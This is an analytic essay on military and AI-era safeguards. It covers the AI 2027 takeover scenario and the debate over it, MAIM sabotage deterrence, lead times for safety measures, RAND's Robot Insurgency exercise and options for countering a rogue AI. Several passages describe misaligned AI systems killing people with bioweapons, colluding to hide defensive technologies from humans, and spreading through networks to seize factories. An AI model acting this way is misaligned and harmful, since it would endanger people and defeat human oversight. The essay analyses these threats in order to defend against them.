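Hidden access to a computer network can give an attacker the same kind of surprise as a truck full of drones. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy has already compromised its systems. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win, and a country that seems prepared, even to itself, might lose as quickly as an unprepared one.

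### Wars that outlasted the opening strike

The American campaign of 2026, eight months after that ceasefire, was a harder test for Iran. Iran kept fighting after the opening strikes killed its supreme leader. Its preparations didn't prevent enormous damage to the country, but they did prevent the attackers from getting a quick political result.

Ukraine was unevenly prepared for Russia's invasion on 24 February 2022. The United States had warned of an invasion for months, and shortly before it began, Ukraine moved many of its aircraft and air-defence units away from their known bases, so Russia's first missiles hit some sites that Ukraine had already left. Russia expected to control Kyiv within days but withdrew from the area in early April. In the south, where Ukraine's defence was much weaker, Russian troops took the city of Kherson by 2 March, within a week of invading.

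Afterwards both countries mobilised more soldiers and built fortifications and drone factories, but neither had won a decisive victory by August 2026. Western estimates of their combined dead and wounded passed one million in 2025.

Those casualties are a reason not to treat a long war as a success. A slower conflict leaves more time for mediation and for safeguards that take a long time to set up, but people die throughout it. Preparation does the most good if it deters the other side from attacking.

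These cases also don't let us separate the effect of preparation from other things that prolong a war. Iran and Ukraine are large countries, Ukraine has received foreign weapons, and a government that expects to lose its independence will keep fighting with very few resources. But the cases do show that an attacker with better sensors and a perfectly timed first strike can't count on a quick end. Israel's first strike in 1967 was decisive because Egypt had left so much of its air power exposed and Israel's army could take advantage at once.

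### Would rival AIs have built defences by then?

People also disagree about this question when the war is between AI and humans. In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI system, meaning one whose goals conflict with what its makers wanted, releases hidden biological weapons in mid-2030. Most people die within hours. The attack takes an unprepared humanity by surprise and succeeds almost completely.

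In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objects that the scenario gives the attacker extraordinary powers and leaves everyone else's defences roughly where they were. He notes that medicine in the scenario has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, and argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install air filters and virus sensors in buildings. Such defences wouldn't have to save everybody. A high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and could lose it.

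Buterin names three conditions for this. Local authorities have to control physical security, so that the attacking AI doesn't already command the defenders. Their systems have to withstand its hacking. And people must still be willing to defend themselves, which a sufficiently persuasive AI might prevent. He concludes that defence is unrealistic mainly if one actor gets very far ahead.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) accepts much of this. He agrees that a friendly rival AI could prepare countermeasures quickly enough against any particular method of attack. But he expects AI progress to be so fast by then that a six-month lead would probably be too big, because the stronger system might think of an attack nobody had foreseen or sabotage the countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of one another, though at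 least one would also need an AI that really shared human goals. He suspects that making an AI safe would delay a company by more than three months.

Tom Davidson, who researches how quickly AI might transform the economy, replied in the same discussion that a six-month delay seems fine. He argued that an AI takeover would need large amounts of physical infrastructure, which takes years to roll out, and that the defenders could use those years too.

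The effect of a six-month head start depends largely on how fast each side's strength grows. If both sides double their useful capacity every year, the side that starts six months later always has about 71% of the leader's strength. If capacity doubles every six months, it has 50%, and if capacity doubles every month, it has less than 2%. Davidson's slow factories are close to the first case, and Kokotajlo's accelerating research is close to the last. Both could be right about their own part of the contest, since an AI might be hopelessly behind in software but only slightly behind in the number of drones or air filters its side has built.

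Davidson's argument is therefore strongest for attacks that need an army of robots, and much weaker for a pathogen that one laboratory could make. Defenders also have physical work to do, such as installing sensors in millions of buildings, which takes time.

Technical ability also doesn't guarantee that anyone builds the defence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI for decades, asked in the same exchange why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. Abram Demski, another participant, doubted that the defending AIs would be on the human side. In AI 2027 the best systems form a coalition, so they could secretly avoid developing whichever technology would stop them. Davidson thought people might notice, for instance by comparing the AIs' list of promising defences with a list from human experts. Kokotajlo expected experts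 to disagree too much for a missing item to prove anything.

Lukas Finnveden, also writing there, added that several misaligned AIs might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. If they did, having more rival AIs would not protect us. Having many AI developers helps only if their systems don't all fail in the same way, which is doubtful when they use similar training methods and data.

Kokotajlo conceded that events would probably be messier than in his scenario and might look more like a war, but he still thought humanity would fare badly. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have since come closer to Buterin on one point. In *AI 2040*, their proposal for a better outcome, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, so no single project can get far ahead.

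### Riding out an attack

Governments face a similar problem before any AI goes to war by itself. A country may consider attacking a rival while it still can if it expects that rival to gain a permanent advantage from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (RAND, April 2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy to make such an attack pointless. It takes inspiration from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and keep working, and would develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled forces. The strategy is meant to help whatever course the technology takes, and it doesn't try to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

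Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes something close to this, called Resilient Equilibrium. The plan is to hide, disperse and harden parts of the AI infrastructure and keep spare capacity. The United States and China would also promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He admits that there is too little trust for the promises to work alone, so the plan centres on resilience.

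This approach assumes that retaliation remains possible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* doubts this, arguing that the first country to build a controllable AGI would dominate the others completely. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would struggle to neutralise a nuclear arsenal before its owner noticed and responded. For example, states can keep nuclear command systems physically separate from outside networks. A rival such as China would probably also have time to react if AI progress took months or years, though a sudden leap in capability would shorten that time.

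*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that sanctions, legal penalties and even force might not deter an AI outside human control, since it may not share the incentives that make threats work on governments. It recommends preparing special teams and placing resources in advance. The doubt about punishment applies less to Buterin's kind of deterrence, which relies on the attack failing. An AI that wants to succeed has a reason to avoid attacks that would probably fail, whatever its other goals.

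### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose nearly the opposite of a hardened AI industry. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a country that tries to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could begin by secretly spoiling a model's training, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

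Mazarr thinks the comparison gets the Cold War backwards. Peace then depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike, while MAIM depends on both sides being able to. He also doubts that the threat is believable, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and neither would know exactly when the other had come too close to superintelligence.

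AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) examines that uncertainty. A government that judges its rival's progress by counting its chips may miss a better algorithm, as many American officials did before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It may also mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project for a race to superintelligence and attack for no reason. If each side suspects the other is about to act on such a mistake, both have a reason to act first.

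Supporters of MAIM reply that states will prepare sabotage in any case. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals and plan attacks on their technology. Supporters also see the threat of sabotage as self-defence, because a rival's attempt to dominate the world with superintelligence could count as an act of war. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives the first point some theoretical support. In its simplest model of a race between the United States and China, both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. The model shows why sabotage is tempting, but it doesn't show that sabotage keeps the peace.

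Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see some value in MAIM because mutual sabotage would slow both sides down. They expect it to delay superintelligence but not prevent it permanently. They also say preparation could make MAIM more dangerous, because if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only threat left is a missile strike.

*AI 2040* proposes a deal between the United States and China to slow down AI progress, which both would enforce by "mutually assured compute destruction". The plan is meant to make that destruction less bloody. As Kokotajlo explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, new chips could stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada, so that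 each side could seize the other's without bombing anyone's homeland.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that computing power would keep accumulating while the deal lasted. Using AI Futures Project's own estimates, it calculates that a burst of AI progress that would have taken a year could take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day in 2040. A few days' delay in detecting a violation or destroying the cheater's data centres could then be fatal. The victim might also decide not to retaliate, expecting to lose its own data centres in return.

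Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without human approval. That would remove the delay and make the threat more believable, but it would also recreate the danger of a flash war, since a false alarm could set off the bombing before anyone had time to check it.

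## How long does it take to put a safeguard in place?

A safeguard's lead time is the time needed to design, approve, install and test it. If each step starts only when the previous one ends, the lead time is the sum of all four. Owners in a hurry can overlap the steps or skip the tests, and some safeguards need no design because the parts already exist. Nobody has had to install a safeguard during an AI-on-AI conflict, so the durations here come from wars, accidents and negotiations between people.

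### A repair that came one day late

In the 1991 Gulf War, American Patriot missiles defended bases in Saudi Arabia against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Patriot's computer kept time with a tiny rounding error, which grew the longer the computer ran. After many hours, the radar searched for incoming missiles in the wrong part of the sky.

According to the US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, the Army received Israeli data that revealed the problem on 11 February, and programmers had a corrected version ready by 16 February. It reached the battery at Dhahran on 26 February, a day after a Scud hit a barracks there and killed 28 American soldiers.

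Writing the correction took five days, and delivering it took another ten because the Army had to arrange aircraft and trucks during a war. The software arrived one day after the attack. If an AI system had written the correction in an hour and delivery had still taken ten days, the software would have arrived on 21 February, four days before the attack, even though faster programming would have cut the total time by only a third.

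As a stopgap, the crews could also restart the computer, which took about a minute and reset its clock. On 21 February the Army warned them that very long running times could cause trouble, but didn't tell them how long was too long. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Including a time limit in the warning might have saved the soldiers, even without new software.

An army can now send software to many of its weapons by radio, which saves the time trucks would take to deliver it. But a channel that can change the program on all of those weapons within minutes is also a valuable target for attackers. A faulty update would also reach the whole fleet before anyone noticed the fault.

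### Stopping machines

An order to stand down can work within hours, even on a large scale. On 11 September 2001, the first hijacked aircraft hit the World Trade Center at 8.46 am. At 9.45, the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered every civilian aircraft over the country to land, which it had never done before. About 4,500 aircraft were in the air, and by 12.16 pm only military and emergency flights remained.

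Nobody had to design anything that morning because every pilot already knew how to land at the nearest airport and every controller had a radio. An order to a drone fleet also needs a communication link. The Russian drones that investigators examined after the strike in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for contacting an operator, so nobody could have recalled them. Their owner could only have set a limit before take-off, such as a time after which the drone must land.

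Cutting off a system can be faster still if one company owns it. Shortly before 5 am on 7 May 2021, an employee of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel for the American east coast, found a ransom note on a computer. The company began to shut its pipeline at 5.55 and had stopped all 5,500 miles of it by 6.10. It did not restart the pipeline until 12 May, and many petrol stations in the south-east ran dry before then. That disruption may make managers slower to order a shutdown next time.

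Owning the machines doesn't help much if nobody knows which of them to stop. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The SEC found that staff had received 97 automatic emails mentioning an error before the market opened, the first almost an hour and a half earlier, but the firm hadn't designed the emails as alarms and nobody acted on them. As the losses grew, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from seven servers where it was working correctly. Knight could have switched everything off in a moment, so nearly all of its lead time went on understanding the problem.

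### A network for emergencies

Stopping a dangerous system takes minutes or hours, but building a replacement for a damaged one can take years. Police officers and firefighters struggled to reach each other by radio on 11 September 2001, and in July 2004 the commission that investigated the attacks recommended giving them more radio frequencies. In February 2012, Congress created an authority to build FirstNet, a national network for the emergency services. The authority chose AT&T as its contractor in March 2017, and the network's separate core began operating a year later, nearly 14 years after the recommendation.

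More than half of that time passed before Congress made the decision. FirstNet also relies on much of AT&T's commercial network, so it isn't a true backup. In February 2024 a configuration error at AT&T cut off customers across the United States, including FirstNet users. A backup that has to survive an attack by AI systems would need to share less with the network it replaces, which would probably make it slower and more expensive to build.

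### The American rule on autonomous weapons

Governments can adopt a rule for their own forces without asking anyone else, but even small changes have taken months. The Pentagon first issued the main American rule, Directive 3000.09, on 21 November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. Breaking Defense had reported details of the revision in May 2022, so the work took at least eight months. One official called the result "a clarification, not a major change", according to the U.S. Department of Defense.

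The 2023 version is meant to preserve "appropriate levels of human judgment" by commanders and operators. Some weapons need an extra review by senior officials before development and another before fielding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the military must also test hardware and software, and train operators to understand what the system can and can't do in realistic conditions. Each new weapon therefore has its own lead time under the rule, much of it spent on testing.

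The current revision is moving faster. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Seven weeks after the memorandum, Tan (2026) was still discussing what the update should contain, and wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

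A yearly review makes sense because the technology changes quickly and a decade passed between the first two versions. But under the memorandum, the Pentagon must also "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter of 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how the military would limit the risks of a revision that shortens testing or weakens human judgement. He has a point, because testing is one of the barriers that slow deployment, so a government that writes a new rule in 90 days could end up with a weaker safeguard than it had before.

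Congress may write part of the rule into law. A Senate committee finished work on a draft defence bill on 10 June that would require appropriate human judgement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Bill text from the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2026) would also require designers to give human operators a way to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended or illegal ways. Engineers can easily include such a switch while they are still designing a weapon, but adding it to thousands of weapons already at the front would take much longer, as the Patriot repair shows.

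### Agreements between rivals

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The crisis ended on 28 October. The two countries signed an agreement to set up a direct line between Moscow and Washington on 20 June 1963, and the line was working by 30 August, ten months after the crisis ended.

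The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline quickly for two enemies. The Cuban missile crisis had just frightened both of them, the line took no weapons away from either, and it used existing teleprinters and cables. Installation took only 71 days. Moving the line to satellites took much longer: the two governments agreed to it in September 1971, and the new system wasn't ready until January 1978. Leaders first used the hotline in a serious crisis in June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, almost four years after it was ready.

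The United States and China took a year to agree on one sentence about AI and nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping decided in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and on 16 November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement includes no inspections or technical measures, so there was nothing to install or test. It probably confirmed what both militaries were already doing. It is useful as a shared standard, but neither side can use it to check what the other's systems would do in a crisis.

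Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since May 2014, under a convention on conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified. Before a review conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing anyone to binding rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, blames Russia for the failure to commit to binding rules, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States.

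The convention works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty without the objectors, as supporters of the treaty against anti-personnel mines did. Canada launched that effort in October 1996, 122 countries signed in December 1997, and the treaty took effect in March 1999. The United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three could be just as quick, but it wouldn't bind the countries most likely to fight each other with such weapons.

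On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Britain plans to pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, which includes the United States, Russia and China. The G20 also works by consensus, so the compact could meet the same obstacle as the Geneva talks.

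### Which steps could AI shorten?

The table measures each case from the event or recommendation that first made the need clear, or from the first public sign of the work. A different starting point would change some totals considerably. Each row is based on one or two well-documented cases, so the numbers are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

| Safeguard | Case | Design | Decision | Installation | Testing | Total |
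|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to stand down | Civilian aircraft over the US, 2001 | None needed | 1 hour | 2½ hours | None | 3½ hours |
| Cutting a system off | Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | None needed | About 1 hour | 15 minutes | None | A little over 1 hour |
| Updating fielded weapons | Patriot software, 1991 | 5 days, including the decision and any tests | Within the 5 days | 10 days | Within the 5 days | 15 days |
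| Building backup communications | FirstNet, 2004–2018 | 5 years, including the contract | 7½ years | 1 year for the core | No separate figure | Nearly 14 years |
| Adopting a national rule | Directive 3000.09, 2022–2023 | At least 8 months, including the decision | Within the 8 months | Separate for each weapon | Separate for each weapon | At least 8 months |
| Concluding an international agreement | Moscow–Washington hotline, 1962–1963 | 8 months, including the decision | Within the 8 months | 71 days, including tests | Within the 71 days | 10 months |
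| Concluding an international agreement | Autonomous weapons talks, since 2014 | 12 years so far | Not before 2028 | Not started | Not started | At least 14 years |

AI can save the most time on design, especially for software, where it now writes many repairs in under an hour. The Pentagon has begun to set rules for this work. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the department's chief information officer signed the guidance on 31 August 2026 and that it took effect eight days later. The guidance needed only one official's approval, and nobody had to build anything to put it into effect.

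Testing is harder to shorten. An AI system can find many faults by running thousands of simulated battles overnight, but the simulations include only the enemy tricks that somebody thought of. Installation time depends on whether the safeguard is software or physical equipment. A program can reach a million computers in an hour, but a radio mast takes longer because a crew has to pour concrete and build it.

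Decisions often take longest, and AI helps least when the delay comes from disagreement. Even if an AI assistant had drafted a treaty on autonomous weapons in an afternoon in 2014, Russia could still have rejected it. Some decisions are slow for procedural reasons, such as the number of offices that have to approve them, and governments can fix those without AI. For example, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a Pentagon memo meant to cut lengthy approvals for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones.

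AI will therefore probably make software defences much faster to put in place but barely speed up treaties. Attackers will also save time on design, and they don't need a rival's consent, so agreements may lag even further behind the weapons they are supposed to limit than they do now. The United States is already organising for this kind of war. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026, and that two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it.

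### A crisis with a week to respond

RAND has tested how officials might cope with an attack by AI systems when most of these safeguards are missing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours, with 11 to 14 players in the roles of the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of whom played in the last run. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

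The game began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, one game week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. By then the agents had spread through networks around the world and were taking over factories. Nobody knew the agents' goals, and the agents didn't communicate.

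The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a war over Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its help in the same week. Besides wasting time, a wrong guess might therefore turn the partner America needed into an enemy.

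Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. The players wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots and drones. If it takes a week to identify the attacker and a day to isolate a data centre, a government that has agreed to act without waiting for the identification isolates the data centre on day one instead of day eight.

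Even then, the government would have to know which machines to isolate. The players doubted that it could shut down robots, vehicles and drones selectively, or perhaps at all. To do so, it would need to know which machines were in use and have arrangements with their manufacturers, some of them abroad. Some players suggested putting physical switches inside the machines, since an attacker who controls the software could block a shutdown command. Two groups also raised concerns about security and civil rights, because whoever controls such switches can turn off other people's property.

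Players concluded that three things would have to exist before the crisis: a team able to analyse AI systems and trace attacks quickly, infrastructure with backups and secure communications, and a detailed response plan. They also wanted a private channel for discussing rogue AI with China. The Moscow hotline took ten months to set up, but a crisis like this one would leave about a week.

The exercise gives these conclusions only limited support. The week between the turns was scripted, so it is not an estimate of how long attribution takes or how fast AI agents could spread. The second turn began with the agents already spread around the world, which made a late response look hopeless. No group played with the missing safeguards in place. Smith and colleagues may let future players trace the attack quickly, which would show whether doing so changes their decisions.

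### Emergency options against a rogue AI

The Robot Insurgency exercise ends with players looking for a way to strike back at AI agents spread across the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways to do this that the United States might be able to use alone, at short notice and worldwide. Vermeer, a RAND scientist who also worked on the exercise, assumes an AI so dangerous that a government would accept enormous damage to stop it.

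The most violent option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that can destroy electronics on the ground. The warheads already exist, so this option needs less preparation than the others. But strongly affecting even a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses of unknown length between them. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse considerably, and large data centres may be among the better protected. Nobody can find out how well the method works without trying it. It would probably wreck power grids that people need in order to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake it for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer thinks it may not be viable.

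The internet has no central off switch. A government could try to disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, or to disconnect the cables. Disabling the directory is more practical because nine of the 12 organisations that run its top level have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies would keep much of the directory working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need names. Disconnecting the cables would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world. Vermeer considers that infeasible unless the owners first rebuild the network to allow quick disconnection, which would presumably take years.

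An internet shutdown would also disrupt payments, emergency services and factories. At best it would contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove every copy without using the internet to coordinate.

The third option is to send specialised AI after the rogue one. One type would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, while another would track down the rogue AI and delete it. These tools could do far less damage than a pulse or a shutdown, and Vermeer considers them relatively more promising. But they are still only ideas, and most of their technical requirements are unknown, so nobody can say how long they would take to build. They might also escape control. Restrictions that keep them safe could make them too weak to win, though they might make up for that by using whole data centres openly, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing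 power.

None of the three is a reliable emergency plan, and Vermeer concludes that preventing such a crisis matters most. But his pessimism applies to measures that one country improvises alone. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as separating parts of a network or cutting the power to a data centre. He argues that countries that coordinated in advance could carry out many of these quickly and at the same time. Each power company would need to know beforehand which data centres it supplies and whose order to obey.

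## What can defences installed in advance do, and how do they fail?

Owners of defences installed in advance do the slow work of design, approval and testing in peacetime, so the only delay left during a conflict is the time needed to detect an attack and trigger the response. For example, a power company with a plan for disconnecting data centres has little left to do in a crisis except cut the power. Market circuit breakers and prepared network configurations reduce the delay to seconds.

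The drawback is that people have to choose the response before they know what the attack will look like, and they may not be able to correct a bad choice later. Once a military has fielded an AI weapon, the conditions for overseeing it are largely fixed, according to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI. It recommends certifying such weapons before the military awards a contract, so that commanders know where each one is most likely to fail. Certification takes time too, but delay does much less harm in peacetime than in combat.

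### Ninety seconds on an Aegis ship

Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, links a ship's radars, computers and missiles. A radar 20 metres up can first see a missile flying five metres above the waves when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship 92 seconds later. A missile three times as fast takes 31 seconds.

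Most of the work that makes a response possible in that time is done long in advance. Engineers test each version of Aegis in simulations, at sites on land and in trials at sea, and tell crews about any defects they find (Watermolen, 2025, *The shield of the fleet*). The captain then writes battle orders, which set out how freely the officer on watch may release weapons and which responses the crew has planned in advance (FAS, *Battle Orders*, a Navy course slide). Operators also enter "doctrine statements", rules that define automatic actions against targets meeting certain conditions, according to a manual reproduced by Integrated Publishing. A rule might cover any unidentified object flying towards the ship faster than a set speed.

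When an attack comes, the radar detects the incoming object, and a computer merges the data from several sensors into one track. Another program works out where and when a missile could intercept the object. An operator normally chooses the weapon, but in a mode called auto-special, Aegis launches missiles by itself against whatever it has identified as hostile, according to Klare's (2018) review of Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*.

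People can still stop the system from firing at several points. The crew can leave the automatic mode off, and in the lower states of readiness no weapon can fire until operators take further steps, according to FAS's *Weapon Posture 1*. In auto-special, operators can abort a strike, and a key-operated switch can block every launch. But if an operator needs 20 seconds to recognise a mistake, only 11 of the 31 seconds that a fast missile allows are left. In practice, the most important human decision is whether to turn the automatic mode on. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that countries have had such modes since at least the 1980s but have not used them widely in war, so there is little evidence of how well they work against a serious opponent.

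### Two wrong targets out of eleven

Automatic interception typically fails by firing at the wrong thing. The best-documented case is the American Patriot system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Patriot System Performance* (2005) summarises the findings of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was guarding, and the board counted eight successes and one probable success. But in two other incidents Patriot batteries fired at friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. One battery had classified its target as a missile aimed at its radar, and the other had classified its target as a ballistic missile.

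According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, 18% of Patriot engagements (two out of 11) hit friendly forces. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one in 20,500. A system can avoid shooting down 99.995% of friendly flights and still get 18% of its engagements wrong if friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

The panel found three main causes. The electronic signals that identify friendly aircraft worked very poorly, as exercises had already shown. Patriot batteries had weak links to other radars and could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic, and crews were trained to trust the software. The panel noted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but Iraq fired only a few missiles, and the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

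The panel recommended repairing the identification system, setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control. More control takes time, and in a heavy attack a crew that checks every target may check some too late.

Having a person decide also doesn't guarantee a better decision. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 jets near Yemen and shot one down, though both aviators survived. Equipment on the ship and on a radar aircraft had malfunctioned, so the jets appeared as "unknown" contacts and the crew took them for cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds rushed training to the causes. The investigation found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor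 prudent", as quoted by Task & Purpose, but he had relied largely on the same faulty information that a computer would have used. The Navy spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

Three American F-15E jets went down over Kuwait in March 2026 during an Iranian attack. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people who suspect a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. If they are right, the incident is weak evidence about automatic defences, though it shows how hard it still is to identify aircraft in a crowded sky.

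### Weapons that stop by themselves

A military can also restrict its own weapons in advance, so that a mistake does little damage even if nobody notices it. Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the damage a faulty system can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long people take to correct it. If nobody can reach a faulty autonomous weapon, it may keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. If every weapon of that type has the same fault, they may all do so at once.

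Limits on area and time cap this damage. Without them, a drone that flies at 180 kilometres per hour and has fuel for two hours could strike anywhere within 360 kilometres, an area of about 400,000 square kilometres. If its software lets it attack only within ten kilometres of a chosen point, the area shrinks to 314 square kilometres, less than a thousandth as much. Israel's Harpy drone works roughly like this, searching a designated area for enemy radars and attacking them without further orders.

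An area limit fails if the weapon's navigation is wrong. In late 2024, Ukraine sent false satellite-navigation signals to Russian attack drones, and dozens of them strayed into Belarus, Russia's ally. A drone can avoid such errors by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, as the one that exploded in Zaporizhzhia did. That takes a small computer and recent pictures, and pictures of a city under bombardment quickly go out of date.

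A weapon's authority to attack can also expire. Since 1996 an international protocol has required anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves. At least 90% must do so within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The drawback is that the minefield disappears on schedule even if the enemy is still coming. The main American rule on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems*, doesn't cover mines.

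Some weapons have a lock that opens only with a code. The United States began fitting such locks to nuclear weapons in Europe in the 1960s. People who might have to fire quickly may find a way around the lock. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that for years the Air Force set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied it. A separate headquarters can keep the codes to prevent such workarounds, but then an attack that destroys the headquarters may also disable the weapons. In the interview, Scharre calls this the "always/never" dilemma, because nuclear weapons must always work when the legitimate leader orders their use and must never work otherwise.

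### What Petrov checked

The third kind of advance protection is a deliberate delay, such as a rule that nobody may retaliate until a person has checked the warning. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when the Soviet early-warning system reported five missiles heading from the United States. Petrov later said he had put the chance that the attack was real at 50%, but he told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. He was right, as the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches.

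Scharre says in the interview that Petrov had three reasons for doubt. He knew the satellite system was new, and that new technology often fails. He thought an American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also called the ground radar operators, who saw nothing.

The first two checks took almost no time, so an officer who had learned beforehand to ask such questions could still make them in a much faster crisis. The radar check takes longer, because a ground radar can't detect an intercontinental missile until the missile rises above the radar's horizon, which takes more than ten minutes for a launch on the other side of the world. Until then, an empty screen proves very little. An officer who must answer within three minutes has only the first two checks, and in Petrov's case they might have left him with close to even odds that the attack was real.

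Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, suggested that an AI system might have done as well as Petrov. Today's language models can describe what a nuclear war would mean, and developers can train them to be cautious. A model could assess within seconds whether a five-missile attack is plausible. But in the simulated crises described earlier, some models' decisions changed when researchers changed the language or a few sentences of the instructions. A check by AI would need thorough testing for this weakness, and it would add little if it relied on the same sensor data as the alarm.

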